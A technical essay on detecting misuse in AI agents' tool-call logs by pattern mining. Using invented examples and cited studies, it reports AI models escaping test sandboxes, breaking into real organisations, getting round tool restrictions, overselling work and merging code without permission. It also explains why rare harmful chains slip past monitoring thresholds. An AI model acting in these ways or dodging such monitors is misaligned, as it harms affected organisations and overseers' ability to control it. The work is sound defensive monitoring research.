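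Minimum support has no standard value. *TiVy* (2025), a method for summarising large sets of time series, leaves the choice to the user and notes that lower values let longer patterns through. Belaid and Lazaar (2021), in *Frequent Itemset Mining with Multiple Minimum Supports*, call the choice "a real dilemma", because a high minimum misses rare combinations and a low one produces many meaningless ones. Knowing how rare serious harm is in practice helps in choosing a value.

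### How rare serious harm can be

One published count, from Anthropic, covers tests of the company's models, not customers' use. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests. Its staff looked for a defined condition, namely any sign that Claude had reached the internet from a test environment that should have been sealed off.

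Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic found them by reviewing 141,006 test runs in which this could have happened. In all three, the task was to break into a fictional network, and the instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. The incidents involved six runs. In four of these, which were repeats of one test, Claude attacked the same company.

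By our calculation, six runs are 0.0043% of the total. A pattern would need to appear in 1,411 runs to meet a 1% minimum and in 142 to meet a 0.1% minimum. Even a minimum of five runs would exclude the largest incident, assuming all four of its runs left the same calls in the log. The other two incidents were single runs with little in common. In one, Claude published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. In the other, it scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

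The count has since risen to seven runs. In September, Anthropic reported that its first search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

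We calculate that the first scan flagged 1.9% of the transcripts, so a miner with a 1% minimum support would have kept an item for "sign of internet access". But only about one in 1.3 million of the flagged transcripts belonged to an incident. The incidents were easier to find by searching for a condition than by counting patterns, because a search can return a chain that happened only once. However, someone has to think of the condition first, and Anthropic started looking only after another company's disclosure, when the earliest incident was about six months old.

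Operators who check only some of their logs will see fewer rare cases, and may see none. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), before July the company monitored some high-risk tests but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts. If the sample had been a random tenth of the 141,006 runs, it would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six runs and an 11% chance of including two or more. The relative support would be the same on average, but most samples would contain one case or none.

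Less serious misconduct can be much more common. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used a language model to judge real coding sessions from the public SWE-chat collection and from developers at the research organisation Transluce. Zhang counted a case as severe if it was blatant or had serious consequences. Severe "overselling", in which an agent misleads the user about how complete or certain its work is, occurred in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's. Severe cases of weakening or avoiding review, such as merging code without permission, occurred in 1.9% and 0.0% respectively.

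Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports a far higher rate in a small set of tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge with internet access deliberately enabled and the usual safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations.

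| Behaviour and data | Sessions or runs | With the behaviour | Share | Needed for a 1% minimum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Out-of-scope actions, UK tests | 43 | 9 | 21% | 1 |
| Severe overselling, SWE-chat | 4,788 | about 86 | 1.8% | 48 |
| Severe overselling, Transluce | 3,627 | about 4 | 0.1% | 37 |
| Break-ins, Anthropic's July review | 141,006 | 6 | 0.0043% | 1,411 |
| Break-ins, Anthropic's wider search | about 481 million | 7 | 0.0000015% | 4.81 million |

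With the same 1% minimum support, severe overselling could pass in one collection of coding sessions and would fail in the other. An analyst who copied a minimum from another study could easily choose the wrong one.

These shares are also more favourable than a miner's results would be, because they count every session in which somebody judged that the behaviour occurred, whatever calls the agent made. Overselling happens mostly in the agent's messages to the user and might leave no trace in a log of tool calls. Merging code without permission does leave a call, but merging with permission leaves the same one.

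A 1% minimum can exclude a whole class of important calls. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of the actions in a sample of 998,481 customer tool calls, or about 8,000, were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If an analyst counted support by call and used "irreversible action" as an item, the miner would discard it. Counting by session would probably raise its support, because one irreversible call marks the whole session, however many other calls it contains.

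### Relative and absolute minimums

An analyst can set the minimum support as a share of all sessions or as a number of sessions. *Alice and the Caterpillar* (2025), which proposes a way to assess mining results, defines it as a number. The two are interchangeable in a single log, since 0.05% of 100,000 sessions is 50 sessions, but as the log grows, 0.05% becomes more than 50 sessions.

Suppose the invented company keeps its log for ten times as long and the thefts continue at the same rate. The detailed pattern, a full-table query and an email to a never-seen domain, would then occur in about 80 of a million sessions instead of 8 of 100,000. Its relative support would stay at 0.008% however much data the company added, so it would still fail a 0.05% minimum, which is 500 sessions in a million. But it would pass a fixed minimum of 50 sessions, which it should reach once the log holds about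 625,000 sessions.

More harmless coincidences also pass a fixed minimum as the data grows. If two unrelated calls occur together in 10 of 100,000 sessions, they will occur together in about 100 of a million and pass the same minimum of 50. The analyst finds the thefts but also has many more patterns to read.

The rate may not stay constant either. When Anthropic widened its search from 141,006 runs to about 481 million transcripts, the number of runs involved in incidents rose only from six to seven. We calculate that their relative support fell by a factor of almost 3,000. The extra transcripts were mostly from other kinds of work, so they raised the total far more than the count. A company that pools the logs of all its agents will lower the relative support of a theft by one of them in the same way.

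Narrowing the log has the opposite effect. If the analyst mined only the 400 invented sessions with a full-table query, the detailed pattern would have a support of 2% and pass a 1% minimum. This is an easy way to find the thefts, but it works only if the analyst already suspects that full-table queries matter. Some coincidences would also pass, because 1% of 400 is only 4 sessions.

Some operators set an absolute minimum for other reasons. In its study of customers' tool calls, Anthropic used a privacy-preserving tool to group similar actions and left out any group with too few distinct calls or too few customers. A kind of misuse confined to one customer would probably be missing from the results, however often it occurred.

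### Chance and small counts

Even if the analyst knows the rate of a harmful chain, the number in any particular log depends on luck. Suppose cases arise independently and the log should contain λ of them on average. The probability of exactly k cases then follows the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

If one case of a harmful chain is expected, there is a 36.8% chance of seeing none and a 36.8% chance of seeing exactly one. A minimum support of two sessions would therefore miss the chain about three times out of four. If five cases are expected and the minimum is ten, the chain passes only about 3% of the time.

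| Cases expected | Chance of at least 2 | Chance of at least 5 | Chance of at least 10 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 26% | 0.4% | almost 0 |
| 5 | 96% | 56% | 3% |
| 10 | over 99% | 97% | 54% |
| 20 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

A minimum support equal to the expected number of sessions is too high. If the detailed pattern occurs in 8 sessions per 100,000 on average, a minimum of 8 would miss it in about 45% of logs that size. Lowering the minimum to 5 would cut the share missed to 10%.

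The problem is worse when an operator mines the logs a short period at a time. Suppose the 100,000 sessions cover 20 weeks, or 5,000 sessions a week. The detailed pattern would occur 0.4 times in an average week, and the chance of seeing it at least twice in a given week would be about 6%.

However, misuse often comes in bursts, which the formula does not account for. Four of the six runs in Anthropic's July review were attempts at the same test, and a thief who finds a working method may well use it several times in a few days. If all six invented thefts fell in one week, they would make up 0.12% of that week's sessions, 20 times their share of the whole log. Mining both short and long periods makes sense, because short periods are better for finding bursts and long ones are better for finding thefts that happen every month or two.

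### Variants, longer chains and split sessions

The support of a pattern is usually lower than the number of times the harm occurred, because the same harm can be done in different ways. Another invented company has 20 thefts of customer data in its log and a minimum support of 10 sessions. The agent emails the data in 12 of the thefts, uploads it to a file-sharing service in 5, and posts it on a public web page in 3. If no harmless sessions match these three patterns, their supports are 12, 5 and 3, and the miner keeps only the email pattern.

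Agents produce such variants without trying to hide anything. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran agents on 200 questions that required searching for and combining information, repeating each question ten times with each of four language models. The agents had only three tools and took about five steps per question, yet ten runs on the same question produced an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different action sequences, depending on the model.

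Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran a similar test with ten tools and 19 office tasks, such as finding an email, looking up its sender and scheduling a meeting. Six models did each task ten times, or 1,140 runs in total, and averaged 1.6 to 3.3 different tool sequences per task. To measure how similar two runs' tool names were, Yagubyan counted the changes needed to turn one run's list into the other's, divided by the length of the longer list and subtracted the result from 1. "Query, compress, email" and "query, email" differ by one deletion, so their similarity is 1 minus a third, or 0.67. For arguments, similarity is the share of names and values that the two runs have in common.

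The average similarity was 0.87 for tool names and 0.69 for arguments. When the request was vague, as in "help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", argument similarity fell to 0.52. Yagubyan found that varying the arguments hardly reduced the agents' success, since many differences were only in wording or format. But if a miner uses exact arguments as items, these differences split the count again.

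Allowing gaps between calls recovers some of this loss, but not when an agent replaces a step or changes the order. Both studies also used short tasks, and an agent has more chances to vary its calls in longer ones.

Recurring misuse can fall below the minimum for the same reason. Suppose the first invented company recorded use of the shared administrator token separately for each tool, and the 1,500 sessions split into 700 with the shell, 500 with a database program and 300 with a file service. None of the three patterns would reach the minimum of 1,000 sessions.

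Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports two kinds of behaviour that illustrate this difficulty. In one, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee. In the other, it used URL shorteners to get around limits in its page-fetching tool. A person can see that both are ways around a restriction, but a mining algorithm would find no shared item unless the analyst had defined one.

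Splitting a chain between sessions lowers the count further. Suppose that in 3 of the second company's 12 email thefts, the agent queries the records in one session and sends them in the next. The pattern's support then drops to 9, below the minimum of 10, although the log still contains 20 thefts.

Adding steps to the pattern can lower its support further, and can't raise it unless the analyst limits the gaps between calls. But extra steps often help to tell a theft from normal work. If the agent deletes the compressed copy after sending it in 6 of the remaining 9 thefts, "query, compress, email, delete" has a support of only 6. It may still be a much better sign of theft than the shorter chain, because somebody sending an approved export has less reason to delete the copy.

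The chain in Anthropic's software package incident was especially long. Claude tried to get a phone number, failed, found an email provider that didn't require one, opened an account with the package registry and published its package. It then used credentials from a computer that had installed the package to enter a security company's database. A miner is very unlikely to find all these steps in the same order twice. It might find the shorter chain of opening an account and publishing a package, but developers do that every day.

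Grouping calls by function limits the loss. In the second company, a single item for "data sent outside", whether by email, upload or web page, would count the variants together. If the three thefts by email were the only ones split off, a query followed by that item would have a support of 17. The broader item would also match more harmless work, which would raise its support even if there were no more thefts.

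### The price of a low minimum

Setting the minimum support at a handful of sessions can let a rare harmful chain pass, but the number of patterns then grows very quickly. With 50 tools, there are 125,000 possible ordered patterns of three calls (50 × 50 × 50), counting those that repeat a tool, and 6.25 million patterns of four. The 2,084 tools in Zavrak's study would allow about 9 billion patterns of three.

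Patterns can recur in a log by chance. Suppose that each of 100,000 sessions consists of ten calls chosen at random from 50 tools. As we read through a session, each call has a 1 in 50 chance of being the next step of a given pattern. The session contains a three-call pattern if this happens at least three times in the ten calls, which has a probability of 0.086%. Every three-call pattern would therefore turn up in about 86 sessions.

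| Calls in the pattern | Possible ordered patterns | Average sessions containing each one by chance |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 2,500 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 125,000 | 86 |
| 4 | 6.25 million | 3.1 |
| 5 | 312.5 million | 0.07 |

The ordered chain of query, compression and email occurs in 90 sessions, so the analyst needs a minimum support of 90 or lower to find it. In the random log, about 45,000 different three-call patterns would meet that minimum. A minimum of 8 is low enough to find the detailed pattern, but about 81,000 four-call patterns and practically every three-call pattern in that log would also pass. Reading just the four-call patterns, at two minutes each, would take 2,700 hours, or well over a year of full-time work.

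Real agents use a few tools constantly and others hardly ever, so patterns of common tools would occur far more often than in this random example, and patterns of rare tools far less often. A theft that combines two rare calls therefore has a better chance of standing out than one that uses the shell and email. Still, the random log shows that passing a low minimum support is very weak evidence of anything.

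A minimum support of one session would keep every pattern that occurs within a session, including every harmful chain. In the random log, it would return about 22 million patterns of five calls, plus all the shorter and longer ones. This is unworkable for long sessions, and each run in Anthropic's incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

Listing only closed patterns does not solve the problem. Every complete session is a closed pattern, because a longer pattern cannot fit inside it. With a minimum support of one, the output would therefore include the entire log plus other patterns, and the analyst would have more to read than the original 100,000 sessions.

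A low minimum is practical when the patterns are short and there are few kinds of item. Bouzenia and Pradel could do without a minimum because their eight kinds of action allow only 4,096 sequences of four actions. They looked at both common and unusual sequences. With 50 kinds of item, an analyst could count all 2,500 ordered pairs, and reading them at two minutes each would take about 83 hours.

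The invented company could therefore mine its log twice. A minimum support of 1%, with patterns of any length, would find the recurring use of the token. A minimum of 5 sessions, restricted to pairs of detailed items, would find the full-table query followed by an email to a never-seen domain. Some methods avoid a single minimum, for example by giving each item its own. Whichever approach the company chose, the pair found in those 8 sessions would be listed among many harmless pairs, and support alone could not distinguish it from a coincidence that also occurred 8 times.

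## Looking below the threshold: methods for rare patterns

If a single minimum support is low enough to catch the rarest misuse, thousands of harmless combinations of common calls also meet it. One of the first methods for avoiding this set different minimums for different items.

### A separate minimum for each item

*Mining Association Rules with Multiple Minimum Supports* (Liu, Hsu and Ma, 1999) illustrates the problem with two supermarket rules, one linking food processors to cooking pans and the other linking bread, cheese and milk to beer. Both have a support of 0.5% and a confidence of 60%, so any single minimum support would keep both or remove both. The first rule is useful because few shoppers buy either product, but the second is meaningless because all four products are so common that many shoppers will buy them together anyway.

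Their solution gives each item its own minimum. The analyst can choose the minimums by hand or use a formula:

Item's minimum = the larger of (a fraction × the item's own support) and a fixed floor

A pattern then has to meet the lowest minimum among its items. The table shows the result for the invented log, with a fraction of 0.5 and a floor of 10 sessions.

| Pattern in the invented log | Minimums of its items | Pattern's minimum | Support | Result |
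|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| "Permission denied" and shared token | 2,000 and 1,250 | 1,250 | 1,500 | Kept |
| Query, compress and email | 10,000, 2,500 and 5,000 | 2,500 | 150 | Discarded |
| Full-table query and never-seen domain | 200 and 250 | 200 | 8 | Discarded |

Both theft patterns fail by a wide margin. For items above the floor, a fraction of 0.5 means that a pattern must appear in at least half of the sessions that contain its rarest item. But only 8 of the 400 sessions with a full-table query (2%) also have an email to a never-seen domain.

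The method would work if the thefts involved an unusual tool. Suppose agents use a database export tool in 15 sessions, and in 12 of these they also email a never-seen domain. Half of 15 is below the floor of 10 sessions, so the minimum is 10 and the pattern passes with 12. Separate minimums help when a rare item nearly always appears in the pattern, but not when the pattern is a rare combination of common calls.

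Lowering the fraction to 0.02 and the floor to 5 would barely let the 8-session pattern through. But a pair of unrelated items would also pass, on average, whenever the more common one occurred in at least 2% of sessions. External emails occur in 10% of sessions, so they would form a pattern with nearly every tool that agents use in 100 sessions or more.

Belaid and Lazaar give a similar example from a shop where cars have a minimum of 1 and bread has a minimum of 1,000, so a single customer who buys both is enough for the pair to pass. They suggest combining only items whose minimums are close. In the invented log, the analyst could set the minimum at 5 for both full-table queries and never-seen domains and leave external emails at 5,000. The miner would then keep the detailed theft pattern and exclude the pairing of a full-table query with any external email. However, the analyst would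 need to know in advance that the two rare items matter, and the miner would miss a theft that combined a rare call with a common one.

Separate minimums also complicate pruning. Query and email keep the original fraction, so the pair needs 5,000 sessions. It occurs in only 2,600, so Apriori would discard it along with every larger set that contains it. One of those sets is query, email and the export tool, which needs only 10 sessions. Liu, Hsu and Ma solve this by sorting the items by their minimums and building each pattern from its lowest-minimum item. Items added later have equal or higher minimums, so the pattern's minimum stays the same as it grows.

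They tested the method on 700 transactions from an application they could not name, with 55 items. With the fraction set to a quarter and the floor to 1%, it returned 8.5% as many sets as a single minimum of 1% did. The reduction was smaller in artificial data, where the items' frequencies were more even, and in one test the method still returned about 60% of the sets. The user of the first data set was happy with the shorter list, but the paper doesn't measure whether the method removed any valuable rare patterns.

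### Rare combinations of common calls

The three calls in the coarse theft pattern are common and only their combination is rare, which is the opposite of the food processor problem. Such a pattern can be a minimal rare itemset, a set that falls below the minimum support although every smaller part of it meets the minimum. In *Towards Rare Itemset Mining*, Szathmary, Napoli and Valtchev (2007) search for rare sets in two steps, first going through the frequent sets and then listing the rare ones.

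The five-session toy log used earlier for Apriori shows how this works. Apriori counted 12 combinations and kept nine. The three that it counted and rejected are the minimal rare itemsets:

- delete
- compress and email
- compress and read

The first two occur only in session 4, the theft. A program could therefore find the theft with almost no extra work by saving the sets that Apriori normally discards.

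In the large invented log, query, compress and email form a minimal rare itemset at a minimum support of 1%. The three occur together in 150 sessions, while each pair occurs in more than 1,000. The full-table query and the never-seen domain are each minimal rare itemsets, so the pair of them is not minimal. With a minimum of 200 sessions, both items would be frequent and the pair would qualify, and query, compress and email would still qualify too. But an analyst who didn't already know these patterns would have no particular reason to choose 200.

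Many harmless sets would qualify too. *Targeting Minimal Rare Itemsets from Transaction Databases* (2023) notes that rare sets are much more numerous than frequent ones in practice, which is why researchers list only the minimal ones. That list can still be long. Suppose a log of 100,000 sessions has 50 unrelated tools, each used in 5% of the sessions. Any two would occur together in about 250 sessions, so with a minimum of 1,000 sessions, all 1,225 pairs would be minimal rare itemsets. With 200 such tools, there would be 19,900. Most of the list would be pairs of ordinary tools that agents have no reason to use together, and the theft pattern would be one entry among them.

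Mining is more complicated when items have several levels of detail. *On Finding Minimal Infrequent Elements in Multi-dimensional Data* (Elbassioni, 2014) extends the definition to categories, using a clothes shop as an example. If few customers buy a jacket with any footwear, the miner reports that combination and skips the narrower one of a jacket and hiking boots. Similarly, if full-table queries rarely occurred with any external email, the miner would report only that broad pair, and the analyst would not see that the never-seen domains were the suspicious part.

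Another approach sets both a lower and an upper limit on support. *FRI-Miner* (Cui, Gan and colleagues, 2021) uses the lower limit to remove combinations that look like noise. It divides rare sets into those with only rare items, only frequent items, or both. Limits of 5 and 1,000 sessions would keep every theft pattern in the invented log, but also a huge number of coincidences.

Searching only for sets of rare items is more promising for the detailed theft pattern. Apriori-Reverse, an algorithm that Cui and colleagues describe, does this by leaving out every item above the upper limit. Suppose the company has 300 kinds of item that each occur in about 100 sessions. Two unrelated items would share only 0.1 sessions on average, so a pair that shared 8 would stand out. Even full-table queries and never-seen domains, which are more common, would share only 2 by chance. The main source of false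 leads would be rare tools that belong together, such as two functions of an MCP server that only one team uses. The analyst could remove many of these by ignoring pairs from the same server. But the search would miss the coarse chain because its three calls are common.

*Pattern Detection with Rare Item-Set Mining* (Adda, Wu and colleagues, 2012) proposes using rare sets to find suspicious behaviour in web applications. It argues that normal behaviour is very frequent and suspicious behaviour is less so, for example among people at an airport. This is only partly true of the invented log. The thefts are rare, but so are thousands of harmless combinations, and the company's most widespread misuse, using the shared token after a refusal, occurs in 1,500 sessions. Rarity is therefore a reason to look at a pattern only when there is some other sign of harm.

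### Strong associations at any support

Some measures can replace minimum support. One is all-confidence, the support of a pattern divided by the support of its most common item. It equals the lowest confidence of any rule that can be made from the pattern. Another is bond, the number of sessions that contain all the pattern's items divided by the number that contain at least one of them.

Unlike ordinary confidence, both measures allow pruning. Adding an item to a pattern can't raise its support or lower either measure's denominator, so neither measure can rise. A miner can therefore find a pattern that occurs in ten sessions, as long as its items rarely occur apart.

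| Pattern in the invented log | Sessions | All-confidence | Bond |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "Permission denied" and shared token | 1,500 | 37.5% | 30% |
| Query and email | 2,600 | 13% | 9.5% |
| Full-table query and never-seen domain | 8 | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Query, compress and email | 150 | 0.75% | 0.5% |

The theft patterns score low because their items mostly appear in different sessions. Query and email are only weakly associated, with a lift of 1.3, but their bond is about ten times that of the detailed theft pattern. Common items often share sessions by chance, which raises both measures. Two tools that each appear only once, in the same session, get the highest possible score of 100%, so the analyst would still want to require a minimum of a few sessions to remove such pairs.

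In *Caractérisation et Extraction des représentations concises des Motifs Corrélés*, Bouasker (2016) used the bond measure to find both frequent and rare patterns. Bouasker then turned patterns into rules for classifying data from KDD 99, a standard dataset for testing intrusion detection, and reported encouraging results. This kind of classification needs labelled examples, so the results don't show that the strongest rare associations in an unlabelled log would be attacks.

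*Finding Interesting Associations without Support Pruning* (Datar, Fujiwara and colleagues, 2001) also aims to find strong associations, but without using support. For pairs, a fast technique called min-hashing puts the sessions in a random order and notes the first session in which each item occurs. The chance that two items have the same first session equals their bond. In 100 random orders, the refusal and the shared token would match about 30 times. The full-table query and the never-seen domain would match about once, so the technique would miss them.

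Wang, He and colleagues (2001), in *Mining Confident Rules Without Support Requirement*, prune rules by confidence instead of support. Suppose a rule is right in 60% of the sessions where it applies. If we divide those sessions by any other attribute, such as the type of agent, the rule must be right at least 60% of the time in at least one group, because the overall figure is an average across the groups. So the program can discard a rule if it finds an attribute for which no group reaches the minimum confidence. It works from longer rules to shorter ones, the opposite direction to Apriori.

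With no minimum support, though, any tool that occurs in only one session produces a rule with 100% confidence for every other tool in that session. The full-table rule, with a confidence of 2%, would rank far below them.

The analyst may not need pruning to find short patterns. A session with 30 different items contains 435 pairs, so 100,000 such sessions contain 43.5 million. A computer can count these in minutes, and deciding which pairs to read is harder. The same sessions contain 406 million sets of three and about 14 billion sets of five.

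### Weighting calls by severity

Utility mining weights items by importance. *Beyond Frequency* (Gan, Lin and colleagues, 2019) describes it using a shop, where each product has a profit per unit and each transaction records how many units the customer bought. The utility of a set of products is the total profit from those products in all the transactions that contain the whole set. The miner keeps sets above a minimum utility, so a few high-profit purchases can count for more than many low-profit ones. The weight can also represent risk instead of profit.

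In a tool-call log, the quantity could be the number of customer records a query returns. Suppose the invented company has 50,000 customers and an ordinary query returns one record. Each record counts as one point, and all other calls count as zero. The 8 sessions with a full-table query and an email to a never-seen domain would then have a utility of 400,000 points, while ordinary queries followed by emails would have about 2,600 at most. With a minimum of 100,000 points, the detailed theft pattern would pass even if it occurred in only two sessions.

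However, so would every other pattern that contained a full-table query in at least two sessions. If agents read a report template in 300 of the 400 sessions with such a query, that harmless pattern would have a utility of 15 million, far above that of the thefts. This happens because utility adds up the weights of individual calls, while the harm in these thefts comes from the combination of calls. The analyst could give the combination its own weight, but would have to think of the combination first.

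The weights are also a matter of judgement. Stealing one politician's record would score a single point under this scheme, although it might be more serious than stealing a thousand old addresses. The scheme also works only if the log includes the number of records.

Pruning needs a different method here because a longer pattern can have a higher utility. In this example, an external email alone scores zero, and adding the full-table query raises the utility to at least 400,000. Gan and colleagues mention one solution, which is to add up the utility of every session that contains the pattern, including calls outside it. This total can't rise as the pattern gets longer, so if it is below the minimum, the miner can safely discard the pattern and all its extensions.

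Using a single minimum utility for all items has the same problem as using a single minimum support. Gan and colleagues therefore give each item its own minimum utility and use the lowest one among a pattern's items as the threshold for that pattern, much as Liu, Hsu and Ma did for support.

### Limiting the search to dangerous routes

A constraint specifies what a pattern must contain. For data theft, an obvious constraint is that the agent reads sensitive data and later sends something out of the company. This is broader than a watch list of particular chains, because the analyst specifies only the start and end, and the miner finds the tools and the steps in between.

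The constraint can greatly reduce the number of patterns to review. Suppose a log has 50 kinds of item, of which five read sensitive data and four send data out. Only 20 of the 2,500 possible ordered pairs meet the constraint. By our calculation, so do 2,820 of the 125,000 ordered patterns of three calls. At two minutes each, an analyst could read the 20 pairs in 40 minutes and the 2,820 three-call patterns in 94 hours. Reading the three-call patterns is still a lot of work, but a minimum support of 5 sessions becomes realistic, at least for pairs.

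Belaid and Lazaar describe three ways to apply such limits. The analyst can remove unsuitable sessions before mining, filter the patterns afterwards, or build the constraint into the search. Removing sessions first is simple and raises the relative support of the thefts in the remaining sessions, but it doesn't work for constraints that concern the pattern rather than the session. Filtering afterwards fails if the unfiltered list is too long to produce.

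Building the constraint into the search avoids both problems, although it usually requires a new algorithm for each kind of constraint. Belaid and Lazaar use constraint programming, in which the analyst states the conditions and a general solver looks for patterns that meet them. This makes it easy to add conditions such as a minimum number of calls.

A constraint limits the search to the kinds of harm the analyst has in mind. This one would exclude the shared token, because using it doesn't necessarily send data anywhere. *Mining Audit Data to Build Intrusion Detection Models* (Lee, Stolfo and Mok, 1998) raised this objection to constraints that require the analyst to know which patterns are interesting.

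A weaker constraint, which requires less knowledge, is that every pattern must include the most important attribute of a record. For network connections, this was the service, such as email or file transfer. The constraint removed rules that linked, for example, the number of bytes sent with a normal end of the connection. For tool calls, the equivalent would be to require a tool name in every pattern, so that the miner could not report a link between two details of the arguments alone.

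### Comparing thefts with other sessions

Contrast patterns have support that differs greatly between groups of sessions. Those whose support rises sharply from one group to another are often called "emerging patterns". If the company has labelled the six thefts in the invented log, the analyst can calculate each pattern's support separately for the thefts and for the other 99,994 sessions.

| Pattern in the invented log | Share of thefts | Share of other sessions | Ratio |
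|---|---:|---:|---:|
| External email | 100% | 10% | 10 |
| Query and email, in any order | 100% | 2.6% | 39 |
| Query, then compress, then email | 100% | 0.084% | 1,190 |
| Full-table query and never-seen domain | 100% | 0.002% | about 50,000 |

The detailed pattern is about 50,000 times as common among the thefts as elsewhere. No other method here ranks it so clearly above the coarse chain. Minimum support is not an obstacle because the miner can apply it to the thefts alone, where the pattern's support is 100%. Even with so high a ratio, a match is not certain to be a theft. Harmless sessions outnumber thefts by nearly 17,000 to one, so a ratio of 50,000 means only three thefts for each harmless match. As found earlier, 75% of matches are thefts.

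This comparison needs the labels that the detection was meant to supply, so it is useful mainly for finding more thefts like the known ones. It may not need all the labels, however. Suppose the company has found only two of the six thefts and counts the other four as harmless. The detailed pattern then occurs in both known thefts and in 6 of the remaining 99,998 sessions, a ratio of about 17,000. An analyst who read those 6 sessions would find the other four thefts. But this works because all six thefts used the same method, and a pattern based on email would miss thefts that used a file upload.

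Small groups also share irrelevant details. If one person carried out all six thefts on a laptop that appeared in only 40 other sessions, the laptop's name would have a ratio of 2,500, higher than the ordered chain's. The name might help the company investigate that person, but it wouldn't help recognise the next thief. The company could create more examples by having its staff simulate thefts, although these would reflect the staff's own habits.

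Some groups can be formed from the log alone, without anyone judging harm. For example, the analyst could compare one week with the others, or sessions before and after a new MCP server was installed. If all six invented thefts fell in one week of 5,000 sessions, and the two harmless exports fell outside it, the detailed pattern would be about 57 times as common that week as in the rest of the log. Many harmless patterns also change from week to week, such as when a team starts a new project, so the analyst would have to separate these from the thefts.

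### Staged mining in network security

Security researchers faced the problem of rare patterns long before AI agents. In 1998, Lee and colleagues wanted to profile normal network traffic, including rarely used services such as gopher, an early system for finding documents online. With a high minimum support, the miner would find no patterns for gopher, but with a low one it would find unnecessarily many for common services such as email.

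They solved this by lowering the minimum support in stages. The miner first found patterns for the common services at a high minimum. It then halved the minimum and searched again, but every new pattern had to include at least one service that had not yet appeared in any pattern. New patterns could also include common services, because a rare service often occurs alongside them. The miner kept halving the minimum until it reached a limit, such as the frequency of the rarest service.

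This ensured that rare services had patterns, but it deliberately left out rare patterns that involved only common services. Lee and colleagues considered those patterns less representative of normal traffic, but they may be the most important ones for detecting data theft. If the invented company started with a threshold of 1,000 sessions, query, compress and email would all appear in patterns in the first round, so the miner would never report the chain that combines them.

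The miner would probably miss the detailed theft pattern too. Full-table queries and emails to never-seen domains might each first appear in a pattern with a common call, such as a file read, when the minimum fell to 250 sessions. Neither item would then be new when the minimum reached 8, so the miner would skip the pair.

Lee and colleagues tested the approach on a month of network traffic with about 780,000 connections. They mined the outgoing connections from each weekday morning and merged similar rules from different days. The total number of rules kept growing, but the number found more than once levelled off, which they took as a sign that they had collected enough normal data. Classifiers trained on the first 15 or 17 mornings distinguished weekday mornings from nights and weekends better than those trained on 8 or 10. Night and weekend traffic is also ordinary, so the test did not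 show that the classifiers could detect attacks.

The mined patterns were useful for choosing what information to give a classifier, but they generally could not identify abnormal connections on their own. When a pattern contained several email connections of the same size, for example, the researchers added a count of such connections over the previous 140 seconds. The classifiers did much worse without such counts and averages. An analyst of tool calls could use patterns in the same way. If agents often met several refusals before using the shared token, it would make sense to record the number of recent refusals for each call.

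## Testing whether a rare pattern is more than chance

Every method for finding rare patterns also finds coincidences. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a pattern at least as strong as the one in the log. But the usual 5% significance threshold is meant for a single test, and a miner can test millions of patterns in one search.

### Coincidences among rare tools

Without labels, the analyst can test only whether items share more sessions than they would if they were unrelated. Suppose a log of 100,000 sessions includes 1,000 tools that each occur in 5 sessions. Two unrelated tools would share 5 × 5 ÷ 100,000 = 0.00025 sessions on average, so about one pair in 4,000 would share a session by chance. The 1,000 tools form 499,500 pairs, so about 125 pairs would do so. Each of those pairs would have a lift of at least 4,000, while the detailed theft pattern in the invented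 log, a full-table query and an email to a domain never seen before, has a lift of 4.

Sorting by p-value instead of lift doesn't help. The detailed theft pattern occurs in 8 sessions when 2 are expected, which gives a p-value of about 0.001. Two rare tools that appear together in only one session have a p-value of 0.00025, so all 125 coincidences would rank above the thefts. A p-value of 0.001 is also weak evidence in a large search, because 50 kinds of item form 1,225 pairs, and about one of those pairs could reach 0.001 even if no two items were related.

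Chance is a much less likely explanation when two rare tools appear together in at least two sessions. The probability of this happening by chance is about 2 in 100 million for a particular pair, and about 1% for at least one of the 499,500 pairs. An analyst who found such a pair could be fairly sure that the tools were related in some way.

Frequent patterns also need testing against chance. *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* (Hämäläinen and Webb, 2017) describes a search of a standard dataset that used minimum support and confidence. The top 197,183,686 rules all linked things that occurred together less often than chance would predict.

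### Innocent reasons for a shared session

Rare tools are often related because the same person uses them. In Elastic's log, for instance, most MCP servers had only one or two users. Suppose the 1,000 rare tools belong to 200 people, with five tools each, and every person has 50 sessions. Even if people chose among their own tools at random, two tools with the same owner would share at least one session 42% of the time and at least two sessions 7% of the time. About 140 of the 2,000 such pairs would therefore share two or more sessions. All 140 would look highly significant, even though nobody had done anything unusual.

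The solution is to compare each session with the same person's other sessions. If a person has 50 sessions and two tools each occur in five of them, chance alone would put both in the same session 0.5 times on average, so finding them together twice is unremarkable. *Searching for significant patterns in stratified data* (2015) presents FastCMH, an algorithm that makes this kind of adjustment when sessions have labels. It tests whether a pattern is associated with a label after accounting for a category, which could be the user or the type of agent.

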